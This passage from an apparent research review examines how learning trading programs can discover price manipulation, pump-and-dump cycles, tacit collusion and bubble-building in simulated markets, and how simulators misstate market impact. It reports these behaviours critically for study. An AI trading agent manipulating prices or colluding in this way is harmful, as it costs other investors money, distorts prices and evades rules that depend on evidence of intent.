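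Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a clearer warning that June. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her warning doesn't contradict Hall's assessment. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and others. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market, partly to find out what makes their behavior correlated.

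When agents trade by the same rule, the price depends on what all of them do, so each agent may have to model the whole group. To predict the effect of a sale, an agent would need to know how many others use the rule, how much money they manage, and whether they receive the same information. Even complete records of its own orders don't contain this information.

A regulator could collect some of it. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its clients' trades and that the platforms then combine their totals under encryption, adding a little random noise to protect individual clients. In the simulation, with ten million clients, a trading cap based on this noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. The agents would not need to know the total, because the cap would limit their orders from outside.

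## Learning traders that discover they can move the price

The portfolio insurers of 1987 and the agents in Kohli's simulation followed rules written by people. Even CTRACE, which learned the size of its impact while it traded, had an equation for impact from the start. A learning trader can start without either. It tries different trades, keeps track of the rewards and repeats what worked. If pushing the price pays, the trader can learn to do it without any information that its orders affect prices.

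### When buying and selling the same shares can pay

If a share's price is unpredictable apart from a trader's own effect on it, a trader with no special information shouldn't expect to profit from buying and selling the same number of shares (a round trip). If it does profit on average, the profit must come from its effect on the price.

In 2004 the economists Huberman and Stanzl turned this into a formal test. A model of market impact fails the test if any round trip has a positive expected cash flow. Nicolai and Risteska's market could be manipulated because some investors followed a known rule. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies a market with no such investors. That market fails the test because of the shape of its impact.

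With linear impact, a round trip normally can't make a profit. Suppose each share bought permanently raises the price by $0.00001, and each share sold lowers it by the same amount. Buying 100,000 shares a few at a time takes the price from $50 to $51, at an average of $50.50. Selling them the same way takes the price back to $50, at the same average. The trader breaks even, or loses money once temporary impact is included. Different timing doesn't help, because the price depends only on how many shares the trader holds, so the trader passes through the same prices when selling as when buying.

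Tsaknaki and colleagues divide time into periods. In each one the trader buys v shares (a negative v is a sale) at the previous price plus κv, where κ measures temporary impact. The trade then moves the price permanently. If this permanent move is θv, the expected cash flow of a round trip is

(θ/2 − κ) × (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_T²)

The permanent part comes from multiplying each trade by every later trade and adding up the products. Because the trades add up to zero, this total is minus half the sum of their squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so nobody gains when κ is at least θ/2. A smaller κ would let the trader buy for less than the average price along the way ($50.50 in the example), which suggests a badly specified model more than a real opportunity.

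This result can fail when impact is concave, meaning that a large trade moves the price less per share than a small one does. The price then depends on how the trader bought its shares as well as on how many it holds, so the prices at which it buys and sells no longer have to match. For some patterns of trading, the average selling price exceeds the average buying price by more than the temporary costs.

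### A learner against a trader with the correct model

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to adjust a program so that it earns more of a numerical reward. One neural network chooses each trade based on the program's holdings, the time and the current price. A second network estimates how much reward will follow. Neither network contains an equation for market impact. The program practiced on 500 episodes of 21 periods each, and had to close its position in the last period.

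Its competitor had the correct equations but had to estimate the coefficients from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. It then calculated the best round trip as if those estimates were exact. The table gives average profits in new simulations, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money:

| Volatility | Exact coefficients | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Learner, 500 episodes |
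|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| High | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |

At intermediate volatility, the learner did better than a competitor with ten times as much data. At low volatility, it did worse than that competitor, but not worse than the one with equal data. At high volatility, its average of 11 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

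The competitor had trouble estimating the impact exponent. At intermediate volatility, its estimates from 500 orders averaged 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. A trader that treats such an estimate as exact can commit to large trades that look profitable only because of the error. The learner judged its trades by their rewards, so it didn't need to know the exponent. It captured only about a fifth of the possible profit at low and intermediate volatility, but its results varied much less than the competitor's.

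There are good reasons not to expect the same in a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high volatility on Microsoft's share price in 2018, so the learner succeeded only in markets calmer than the realistic one. The exponent of 0.1 is also unusually low. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far, compared with 3.2 times under a square root. Raising the exponent to 0.5 in the paper's formula for a simple strategy with two trading speeds, with the other settings unchanged, cuts the best expected profit by about 95%.

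The model also adds up the permanent impact of every trade, so ten small trades move the price about eight times as far as one trade of the same total size. Real orders seem to have roughly the same impact whether traders execute them quickly or slowly, so the weakness the learner exploited may exist only in the model.

The reward also contributed to the manipulation. It credited the program with the price of every share it bought, which made buying attractive immediately, and the program learned to buy first and sell at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that term, it learned to sell first. Both directions are equally profitable in this market, so profit doesn't explain the program's choice between them. The reward may have led it to keep trading in one direction, and the requirement to close the position then completed the manipulation. A firm could accidentally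 end up with a manipulative program this way, but such a result is weaker evidence that the program worked out how to profit from its impact.

The program in an earlier paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), had even less to discover. Its list of possible actions already included manipulative purchases and sales, so it could only learn when to use them.

### An evolved trader among followers

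A learner can also profit from its influence on other traders. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its most successful attempts, in an artificial market with trend followers. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm found a pump-and-dump pattern, in which a trader drives up the price and then sells to those who followed.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a market with one large trader and 20,000 small ones that tend to buy after prices rise. The large trader is a neural network with only 530 adjustable numbers, and starts with enough money to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares. Zhou and colleagues tested 40 variants in each of 800 generations and used the most successful ones to produce the next.

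Over 2,000 trading days, the resulting trader went through 8 to 11 cycles of driving the price up and then selling, with an average return of 37.7%. Buying and holding lost 33%, and three simple rules based on recent prices also lost money. The reward included a bonus for completing cycles, which could have produced the pattern by itself, but a version trained without the bonus still went through 6 to 11 cycles and made at least as much money.

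In the simulation, the trader could also buy from itself to raise the price. Removing the effect of those trades slightly increased its return, so its profit didn't come from self-trading.

The square-root impact in the paper's title is necessary for self-sustaining cycles but not for profit. Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to two equations in which the price and the trader's holdings influence each other. The equations produce lasting cycles under square-root impact once the trader has enough capital, but the cycles die out under linear impact. The evolved trader still made money with slightly too little capital for lasting cycles, because it could profit from temporary price movements within the 2,000 days.

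The equations also produce cycles when there are no small traders. This shows only that the price would oscillate, since a large trader still needs someone to sell to at the high prices. The small traders in the simulation keep following the same rule despite repeated losses, whereas those in a real market might also learn.

### Learners that hold back together

A learner's profits also depend on other learners. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the single insider in Kyle's model with several learning programs that all know what the asset is worth.

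In the earlier example, with an asset priced at $50 and worth $52, a single insider buys 100,000 shares and expects to make $100,000. Two insiders, A and B, could share that profit by buying 50,000 shares each, but each of them can gain by buying more:

| Shares bought | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 each | $1.00 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A 50,000, B 75,000 | $1.25 | $37,500 | $56,250 |
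| 66,667 each | $1.33 | $44,444 | $44,444 |

In the last row, neither A nor B can do better by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome if they meet only once. Both would prefer the first row. Human traders generally need to communicate to stay there, which is why regulators look for evidence of an agreement, but the programs in the experiment can't communicate.

They use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every trade, the program updates one entry:

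new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit + d × best value in the next situation)

The forgetting rate a determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and d is the weight on future profits. The program usually chooses the action with the highest value, but it sometimes chooses at random to explore, less often as training goes on. The only history in its table is the previous period's price and asset value.

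When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish each other. They traded cautiously while the price stayed near the level that joint caution would produce, and aggressively after it moved far from that level. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. In the example, B's extra purchases raise the price to $51.25 instead of $51. B gains $6,250 once but loses $5,556 in each later period the two spend in the last row, so two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable unless B gives little weight to future profits.

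The programs don't need to see each other's orders for this to work, but the price has to reveal cheating fairly reliably. A 25-cent deviation is obvious if random trading typically moves the price by 5 cents, but undetectable if it typically moves the price by a dollar. Dou and colleagues prove that in their model, even fully rational traders can't sustain collusion through price triggers when random trading is heavy.

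The programs still earned more than competitive profits under heavy random trading, because of an error in their learning. Suppose, ignoring future profits, that aggressive trading is worth an average of $44,000 a period and cautious trading $40,000, and that the program has estimated both correctly. Then bad luck turns one aggressive trade into a loss of $100,000. With a forgetting rate of 0.1, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to $29,600, so the program switches to cautious trading. It then trades aggressively only when it explores, so the error remains. Good luck doesn't cause a similarly lasting error, because the program keeps using an action it overrates and soon corrects its estimate.

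Aggressive trades have more variable results, so they are more likely to produce an unlucky loss of this kind. All the programs become too cautious, and together they earn more than if they had learned correctly. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, the same loss would lower the estimate only to $42,560, and the program would keep trading aggressively.

Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion from biased learning "artificial stupidity", and reports that collusion disappeared at intermediate levels of random trading. Less random trading increases the first kind and decreases the second. Putting more weight on future profits strengthens the first and has little effect on the second. Both kinds make prices less informative and trading more expensive for others.

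In an extension, Dou and colleagues let each program choose how sophisticated its own learning would be. The programs often settled on less sophisticated learning, although any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. A program can make this choice without understanding the value of staying ignorant, by treating the learning setting as one more action and recording which choices are most profitable.

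### Learners that plan a bubble

Goldstein calls the programs in these experiments "reactive" because they respond to earlier outcomes. A second project by the same three economists adds planning, which lets a program anticipate how its current trades will change the situations it faces later.

The market in Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, includes investors who buy after prices rise and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct mispricing. When trend-following was strong, programs with planning modules learned to buy together, driving the price well above the asset's value, and later to sell together. Goldstein describes them turning a rise in value into a larger rise in price, followed by a reversal. The reactive programs did not trade this way.

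Two problems make this harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once a bubble is large, each program would gain by selling before the others, so a plan that was attractive at the start no longer is near the end. And if a program cheats before the bubble has grown, the others can't punish it much, because there is no large profit yet to take away. Without communicating, the programs learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate version of the triggers in the first study.

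This result is more worrying for financial stability than the first. Programs that trade too cautiously make prices slower to reflect information, while programs that build and unwind bubbles make prices swing further than the news justifies. The researchers built the ability to plan into the planning programs, so the experiment tests how the programs used that ability, not whether they would develop it.

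### Remembering one's own trades

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) tested another addition, a record of the current episode. Two learners each had to sell 100 shares over ten periods in an Almgren-Chriss market. The shares started at $10, and each share either learner sold permanently lowered the price by a tenth of a cent.

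The two learners lose the least if each sells ten shares per period. But if one does this, the other gains by selling early, before its rival's sales have lowered the price. In the competitive equilibrium, each sells about 19 shares in the first period and only 4 in the last. The paper's formulas imply that each then loses $13.66 to market impact, compared with $13.00 if both sell evenly.

Koulouris and Campajola varied what the learners could observe:

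| What the learner uses to choose its trades | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Nothing after the start; it commits to a full schedule | Competitive |
| Current price, unsold shares and time | Close to competitive |
| The same, with a network that emphasizes the price | Mostly close to competitive |
| The same information plus past prices and its own past trades | Often cheaper for both than competition |

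In the second version, the network learned to ignore the price almost completely. The third version used the price but still didn't cooperate consistently. Both learners regularly sold more slowly and paid less only when they had the history. Even then, they fell short of the cooperative optimum, including after training six times as long.

A history would help a learner infer what its rival traded. Random price movements in this market are almost zero, so the two learners cause essentially all the changes. If a learner has just sold 10 shares and the price falls by 2 cents, its own sales caused 1 cent of the fall, so its rival must also have sold 10. The learner needs a record of its own trade to work this out.

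But a learner can already calculate how many shares its rival has sold in total from the current price and its own unsold shares. The history adds information about when the rival sold them, which the learner needs to distinguish a sudden speed-up from steady selling and respond to it. This could plausibly explain the result, though Koulouris and Campajola don't show that the learners perform this calculation. The network's structure changed along with its inputs, so memory may not explain the whole result.

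A further experiment shows that learners can seem to collude when they aren't colluding. Koulouris and Campajola changed the market so that each learner's temporary impact affected only its own price, and again made the learners commit to schedules in advance. Both learners paid less than they would have in that market's competitive equilibrium, but they couldn't have been rewarding or punishing each other, because neither could react. Their schedules almost matched the competitive ones for the original market.

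When Koulouris and Campajola fixed one learner on that schedule, the other learned the same schedule instead of taking advantage of it. They attribute this to the limited information the learners received. As with the biased programs in Dou and colleagues' study, poor learning produced results that looked like cooperation.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Q-learning tables are much simpler than modern trading systems, and they grow quickly as the program observes more. A table with ten levels each for price, holdings, time and trading volume has 10,000 situations, and 100,000 entries if there are ten possible actions. Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, trained a Q-learning program to execute orders and found that versions with fewer situations stabilized much faster. Neural networks avoid the table by generalizing across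 similar situations, and three of the studies above used them. The limits of tables therefore cast doubt on particular results, but not on the general finding that learners can profit from their influence on the price.

Training can take an enormous amount of experience. Zhou and colleagues ran 32,000 evaluations of 2,000 trading days each, or about 250,000 years of trading. A real market would change long before a program could learn that slowly, and each mistake would cost money. Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner needed only 500 short episodes, but its market always followed the same equations. A firm would probably do most of the training in a simulator, where the program could learn only about the kinds of impact that the simulator includes.

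Collusion is especially sensitive to the programs' settings. Dou and colleagues gave all their programs the same algorithm, with the same rates of forgetting and exploration. They found that more exploration supports high profits from price triggers only when the programs also forget more slowly. Collusion through biased learning depends mainly on the forgetting rate. Real firms don't coordinate these choices, although they may buy similar software. A competitor with a better algorithm could exploit programs that had become too cautious. Dou and colleagues think few firms would upgrade, because rivals would respond and everyone's profits would fall, but that argument is weaker when new competitors can enter the market at any time.

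The simulated markets leave out much of what might stop these strategies. Most have one asset, a few large traders and other participants who never change their behavior. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and as a proof of concept. Goldstein is less concerned about applying such results to real markets, since the programs can't distinguish a simulated market from a real one, but that doesn't make the simulations more realistic.

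Regulators can't yet check the results against real trading, because market data don't show who uses which algorithm. So the experiments show what learning programs could do under certain conditions, not how often they do it. Goldstein still argues that regulators should reconsider their reliance on evidence of communication or intent. That seems right even if collusion is rare, since such evidence would be missing when learning programs collude.

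### Exploiting influence without a model of it

A program can exploit its effect on prices without any explicit model of itself. When a reactive Q-learner buys too many shares, the price rises and its profit falls, which lowers the value in its table for that purchase. That value combines the program's market impact with everything else that affected the profit, so the table contains no separate estimate of how far the price will move.

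This makes the knowledge hard to reuse. If the firm wanted the program to limit its effect on the price instead of maximizing profit, most of the table would be useless, and the program would have to learn again from new rewards. With a separate impact model, it could reuse its predictions for the new goal.

The table relies on one assumption about the program's own decisions. The update rule adds the best value available in the next situation, as if the program will always choose the best action from then on. This is false during training, because the program sometimes explores at random. CTRACE relied on a similar false assumption about its future estimates. In both cases the designers wrote the assumption into the algorithm, and the program cannot examine it.

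A program that plans also predicts how today's trades will affect later prices, so it has something much closer to an impact model. It can compare sequences of trades, which matters for a bubble because the first purchases are profitable only if the later sales go well. Evaluating such a sequence also requires some knowledge of the program's own future actions, but not of how it makes decisions in general.

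A program with a record of its own trades can separate its effect on the price from other traders' effects and respond to what they did. This record can be very small. Zhou and colleagues replaced their trader's network, which had an internal memory, with a simpler one that had no memory and received only the price and the trader's holdings. The simpler network did at least as well, since the holdings reflected all the trader's earlier purchases and sales and it needed no other record of them.

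Most of these additions came from the researchers. Koulouris and Campajola supplied the history, and the planning programs had built-in planning modules, so their results show that such knowledge can be profitable, but not that agents develop it by seeking profit. The original network in Zhou and colleagues' study is a partial exception. It was not programmed to track its own cycle of buying and selling, but its internal memory came to distinguish the two phases. However, its inputs included its holdings, so the memory may mostly have repeated information already in those inputs.

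## Training in simulated markets that do or do not react to the agent

The learners in the previous section could profit from moving the price because researchers had put them in markets where their orders moved it. Many trading programs instead practice in replay simulators, which play back recorded prices regardless of what the agent does. In a reactive simulator, the agent's orders change later prices. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes replay as by far the most common way to test a strategy. Replay requires only recorded data, and its prices are real.

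### Practicing on recorded prices

Suppose a program practices selling 100,000 shares on a recorded morning with three prices: $50.00, $50.10 and $49.90. In a replay, the best plan is to sell everything at $50.10. Now add the same impact as in the earlier splitting example ($0.00001 a share, with a full recovery between slices). Selling a third at each price is then better:

| Plan | Proceeds in the replay | Proceeds with market impact |
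|---|---|---|
| Everything at the second price | $5,010,000 | $4,910,000 |
| A third at each price | $5,000,000 | $4,967,000 |

The program can't learn from the replay how its own sales move the price. The next recorded price is the same whatever the program sells, so no trade ever earns less because of its effect on the price. Training on more recorded mornings would only make the program better at picking high prices. It becomes a price taker, acting as if its impact model had a coefficient of zero.

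More careful replays store the whole order book and match the program's orders against it. A large order then uses up several offers and gets a worse price, so the program can learn this immediate cost. When Balch and colleagues placed orders twice the size of the best offer, the price jumped and then moved back toward its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. A program trained this way would learn that its impact always fades.

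Balch and colleagues also placed large orders in a reactive market with 100 simple simulated traders. They ran each market twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without, so the difference between the two prices was exactly the order's impact. This time the price settled at a new level. They don't conclude that the reactive market is more realistic, since nobody can rerun a real market to check.

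Researchers still use replays despite knowing about this problem. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) trains its programs on recorded order books and acknowledges that the other traders don't adjust to the programs' orders. It notes that researchers commonly treat the lasting impact of small orders as negligible. But a program's limit orders can influence other traders even if they are never filled. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), other traders react to an imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders, which recorded traders can't do.

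Developers can also add an impact rule to recorded prices. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained the same learning programs under two rules for trading costs. With its default settings, one program traded 19% of its portfolio a day when each trade cost a flat 0.1%. It traded only 1% a day under Almgren-Chriss costs, which rise with the size of the trade relative to market volume. Its total return in the test period was 18% under those costs and 22% under the flat fee. After Abbade and Costa tuned the settings, the daily trading figures were much closer (4% and 3%), so a flat fee doesn't always lead to heavy trading.

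Their simulator can also report how far the program's own past trades are still moving each price, which no real market does. The program learns to respond to an impact that the developers defined and calculated, so its behavior can only be as accurate as their rule for calculating that impact.

Even in a market that reacts to it, an agent can learn the wrong behavior if its reward is badly designed. *ABIDES* (2019) introduced a widely used simulator with a population of artificial traders, and tested it with an agent that made a single purchase. The agent's average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502 as its order grew, because the order raised the price. Since the agent made no other trades, this was presumably a paper profit on shares it still held. An agent trained on this reward would learn to inflate the price of its own holdings, much like the funds that raised their own returns.

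### Why past data may not reveal the agent's influence

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) shows mathematically why better analysis of the recorded data may not help. It defines historical risk as a forecaster's expected error when nobody acts on its forecasts, and deployment risk as its expected error when the forecasts lead to trades. Deployment risk depends on how much money follows the forecasts. The difference between the two risks is called the feedback gap.

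Imagine two markets, where "trade" is 1 if the program buys, −1 if it sells and 0 if it does nothing:

Market A: next return = signal + noise

Market B: next return = signal + 0.2% × trade + noise

If the program made no trades during the recorded period, the two markets produce identical records. Suppose it can predict the signal perfectly, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3%. When it starts to trade on every forecast, its average squared error (in squared percentage points) stays at 0.09 in Market A but rises to 0.13 in Market B. The program can't tell from the records which error to expect. Schmitt proves that this holds for any value in place of 0.2%, so a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help.

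In Schmitt's example, the records contain none of the program's trades. This is a different problem from the hidden information that Thumm and Chen studied, because nothing in the example is hidden. The theorem also applies to a fund with a long trading history if it plans to trade on a scale it has never tried.

The feedback gap can also change which forecaster is better, so a firm that chooses between forecasters on past data can pick the wrong one. Suppose a bold forecaster predicts the whole signal and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. Ignoring noise, and with the signal measured in units of its standard deviation, their squared errors on past data are 0 and 0.56. Now suppose enough money follows each forecast to lower the later return by the full amount of the forecast. The bold forecaster still predicts the whole signal, but trading has reduced the return to zero, so its error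 rises to 1. The cautious forecaster predicts a quarter of the signal when three quarters remain, so its error falls to 0.25.

None of this matters much for a small trader. Schmitt proves that the feedback gap is small when the trades are small or the market is insensitive to them. The forecasting model's complexity makes no direct difference, so a neural network that manages a household's savings can rely on past data even though a one-line rule that controls billions of dollars may not be able to.

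The main remedy is to vary the trades for reasons unrelated to the forecast. A firm could randomize the size or timing of some orders, or introduce a program in stages. With random trades, ordinary regression can recover the effect in Schmitt's linear model, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trades. If an order moves the price by 0.1% on a day when the price typically moves by 2%, a firm would need about 10,000 randomized orders to measure the effect to within about 0.02%. If it measured the price over a few minutes, when the price typically moves by 0.2%, it would need only about 100 orders, but it would learn little about how much of the impact lasts.

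Firms run such experiments. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) describes how AHL Partners, a quantitative trading group, randomly assigned orders within a certain size range to human traders or to algorithms. The experiment could show which traded better, but not the full impact of an order, because AHL carried out every order either way.

Schmitt also suggests testing programs in simulators with realistic impact, but building one requires knowing what realistic impact is. The theorem doesn't rule out other people's orders as a possible source of that information. Real records may contain none of the program's trades, but they contain many large orders from others. Since the market is mostly anonymous, a simulator trained on those orders might react realistically to an agent that was absent from its training data.

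### Neural generators that react too strongly

*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on five neural networks that generate artificial order flow. The networks were trained on four years of messages about orders, cancellations and trades in eight large companies on the Nasdaq, only to predict the next message, as a language model predicts the next word. Given a stretch of real data, such a network can keep generating messages for as long as the researchers like and react to orders they insert along the way.

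In the first phase of the benchmark, the network runs without interference. None of the five networks reproduced the real market's balance of persistent order flow and nearly unpredictable prices, and their prices tended to drift even when nobody inserted an order.

In the second phase, Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted a metaorder of 100 market orders, spaced so that it made up 10% of all market orders while it ran. For the chipmaker AMD, they generated about 400 messages between inserted orders. They ran every test with buying and with selling, and took half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels drift unrelated to the inserted orders. For each stock, they did this 1,024 times in each direction, starting from points on 20 trading days in January 2026, a month that was not in the networks' training data.

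An inserted order can move the price by using up offers or by changing what the network generates next. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated each run with the same starting data and random numbers, but hid the inserted orders from the network. The hidden orders still executed and used up offers, but the network did not react to them. If the price moves much further in the original run, most of the impact must come from the network's reaction.

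The benchmark first checks whether impact follows any consistent law, and only then estimates its exponent and its coefficient, Y. A plain replay of the recorded messages showed no such law on any stock, as it should. All five networks showed one on all five stocks:

| Stock | Exponent | Y | Visible impact as a multiple of blind impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical real market | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | |
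| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3–9 | 9–18 |
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2–9 | 5–26 |
| Alphabet | 0.73–1.21 | 2–13 | 3–26 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7–19 | 8–23 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 13–38 |

The visible runs show that the networks had learned to react to large orders, although nobody had trained them on market impact, but they reacted far too strongly. On AMD, Y was 4 to 17 times its usual value in real markets. On Electronic Arts, the only one of the five companies missing from the training data, it was up to 100 times that value. The exponents were also too high. With an exponent of 1, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far, instead of twice as far.

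The third phase tests whether the impact fades. Nigmatulin and colleagues inserted ten orders, then stopped and let the network continue for ten times as long as inserting them had taken. In real markets, about half of the peak impact remains by then. On AMD, four of the five networks ended with 15% to 36% more impact than when the buying or selling stopped. The fifth network's impact fell, but its price also drifted strongly when nobody traded, so they don't count this as fading. They found no credible fading on the other four stocks either.

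They suggest that the networks don't generate enough new offers to replace the ones that the metaorder uses up. To bring the price back, a network would need some record of the price before the metaorder began. The networks carry information forward from message to message, but they trained on stretches of only 500 to 4,000 messages, while the full metaorder on AMD lasts about 40,000. The two networks trained on the longer stretches did no better, but even 4,000 messages is only about a tenth of the metaorder's length, so this hardly tests the explanation.

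Thumm and Chen's work suggests another possible cause. A network that has learned only what usually happens after heavy buying may keep the price rising as if the buyer were informed, even when the buyer is not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the usual estimates of Y for real markets also include informed orders and are still about 0.5.

Other reactive simulators can instead understate impact. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) trains execution programs in a simulator where the rate of new orders depends on the current state of the order book. When Nigmatulin and colleagues tested a model of this type on AMD, Y was only 0.09, about a fifth of the usual value. Realistic order flow doesn't guarantee accurate impact either. Across the simulators in the benchmark, those with more realistic order flow tended to produce a more realistic exponent on Alphabet but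 a less realistic one on Microsoft.

### What an agent would learn from the wrong impact

Nigmatulin and colleagues didn't train any trading agents in the networks' markets, but their measurements suggest what such an agent would get wrong. Suppose a program expects a price to rise by 0.3% and has to decide how much to buy. An order that moves the real price by 0.1% is probably worthwhile, but if the same order moves the simulated price by 0.8%, the program will learn to trade much less and will miss most of the profit.

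If the impact of each slice of an order never fades in the simulated market, an execution program would learn to trade too fast, because waiting between slices would only expose it to more risk.

The program might even learn to manipulate the price. Suppose its buying raises the price steadily by 20 cents, so the average share costs 10 cents more than the starting price. After the buying stops, the price drifts up to 23 cents above the start. If selling the shares then lowers the price by 20 cents, the average share sells for 13 cents above the start, and the program gains 3 cents a share before fees. In a real market where a third of the impact fades before the selling begins, the average share sells for only about 3 cents above the start, and the program loses almost 7 cents a share. The benchmark tested only single metaorders, so it doesn't establish that selling straight after buying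 would move the price as much as selling alone. But a program that searches for profitable patterns could well find an opportunity like this.

Developers could partly correct the size of the impact by scaling down the simulated price changes. This wouldn't make the impact fade, so the manipulation would still look profitable in the simulator.

Thumm and Chen trained a network on invented markets, which they could run with and without an intervention. They then tested it in the ABIDES simulator, where they could also rerun the market without the order. In units of the price's recent volatility, the network predicted an average effect of 0.38, and the measured average was 0.28 (margin of error 0.05 to 0.50). When they trained the same network on general-purpose random processes instead of markets, it made almost no allowance for the order. Its success therefore depended on their assumptions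 about how markets work.

The network also depended on accurate information about which orders had taken place. When Thumm and Chen gave it fictitious orders in real cryptocurrency data, it still predicted an impact from them. A trading program with faulty records, like Knight's router, would get confident estimates of effects it never had on the market.

### Language-model agents in both kinds of market

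An obvious experiment is to train similar agents in a market that reacts to them and in one that doesn't, then compare what they learn. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoPathBench, a benchmark that could support this comparison. It tests trading agents based on two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. The models don't change during the test. Most of the agents learn by updating written notes or instructions, which they consult in later trading episodes.

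The benchmark has two layers, which Lin and colleagues call exogenous and endogenous. In the exogenous layer, the price follows a fixed path, and a large order gets a slightly worse price but does not affect later prices. In the endogenous layer, the agent trades with five artificial traders that follow fixed rules, and an excess of buying or selling continues to affect the price for some time.

One example from the exogenous layer shows how easily an agent could misjudge its influence. The agent sold four units when the price was 106.43, and the next price was 104.32. The sale had nothing to do with this fall of about 2%. An agent that noted "my selling lowers the price" would be wrong in this market, though the same note would be right in the other one. The information it receives doesn't include which market it is in, and it gets only 15 trading decisions in which to learn: five episodes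 with three decisions each. (A later section considers whether language models can recognize what kind of environment they are in.)

The published results don't show whether the agents learned the difference between the two kinds of market, because neither the main results nor the appendices report separate scores for each. Overall, some methods of keeping notes improved performance on new episodes, but no method reliably revised its rules after the market changed. A test that repeated the same trading episodes 50 times used only the exogenous layer, and the sample notes in the appendix also come from that layer. The notes discuss overpriced assets, order sizes and orders that fail to execute. They don't warn about the agent's own effect on later prices, but in the exogenous layer its trades had no such effect.

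The appendix contains one small hint, from a task where recent orders affect prices unusually strongly. One agent considered four possible sets of instructions, and Lin and colleagues summarize three of them. In all three, the agent trades on the gap between price and estimated value, and two also allow for the cost of the spread. None of the summaries mentions the agent's own influence on the price. This is a single example, and the full instructions may have included more.

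A breakdown by market type would be more informative, especially if it included agents that trained in one market and then traded in the other. If agents trained in the reactive market traded more carefully in both, they would have learned a general habit. If they traded more carefully only where the price reacted, they would have learned to detect their own influence, which is closer to what the strong claim about self-modeling predicts.

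That claim assumes that impact costs the agent money. In a replay with no impact rule it doesn't, so even a perfect learner would have no reason to allow for its own influence. In a reactive simulator the agent has a reason, but it learns the simulator's version of impact. After training in one of the neural generators, it could have a detailed and consistent model of its own influence that was wrong by a factor of ten for the real market, and more training there would only fit that model more closely to the simulator.

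## Forecasts that change what they predict

Once a program trades with real money, its developers no longer have to rely on simulated market impact. They can retrain it on recent prices, which already include the effect of its own orders. This lets it adapt to its own influence without an impact model, but not in the most profitable way.

### Where retraining leads

Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price at the start of each day. A trader buys q units, every unit raises the price of all of them by L dollars, and the risk of holding them costs q²/2. Overnight the price returns to its starting level. The trader's daily profit is

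q(10 − Lq) − q²/2

A price taker treats the gap between value and price as fixed. If the latest data show a gap of g dollars, it buys g units, because q = g maximizes its expected profit, qg − q²/2. Suppose L is 0.5. On the first day, the trader expects a gap of $10 and buys 10 units, which shrinks the gap to $5 and leaves no profit. After retraining, it expects a gap of $5 and buys 5 units. That leaves a gap of $7.50, so it buys 7.5 units the next day, then 6.25, then 6.88, and eventually settles at 6.67. Further retraining changes nothing because the gap is then also $6.67, and the trader earns $22.20 a day.

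A trader that includes Lq in its calculation buys 5 units and earns $25. The price taker also bought 5 units on its second day, but it took that day's $7.50 gap as a reason to buy more.

| Impact per unit (L) | Units bought by a price taker that retrains | Profit | Units bought by a trader that anticipates its impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.09 | $41.30 | 8.33 | $41.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | $22.20 | 5.00 | $25.00 |
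| 0.9 | 5.26 | $13.90 | 3.57 | $17.90 |
| 1.2 | never settles | | 2.94 | $14.70 |

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Soros called this kind of loop reflexivity, but the theory makes it possible to calculate where the loop settles.

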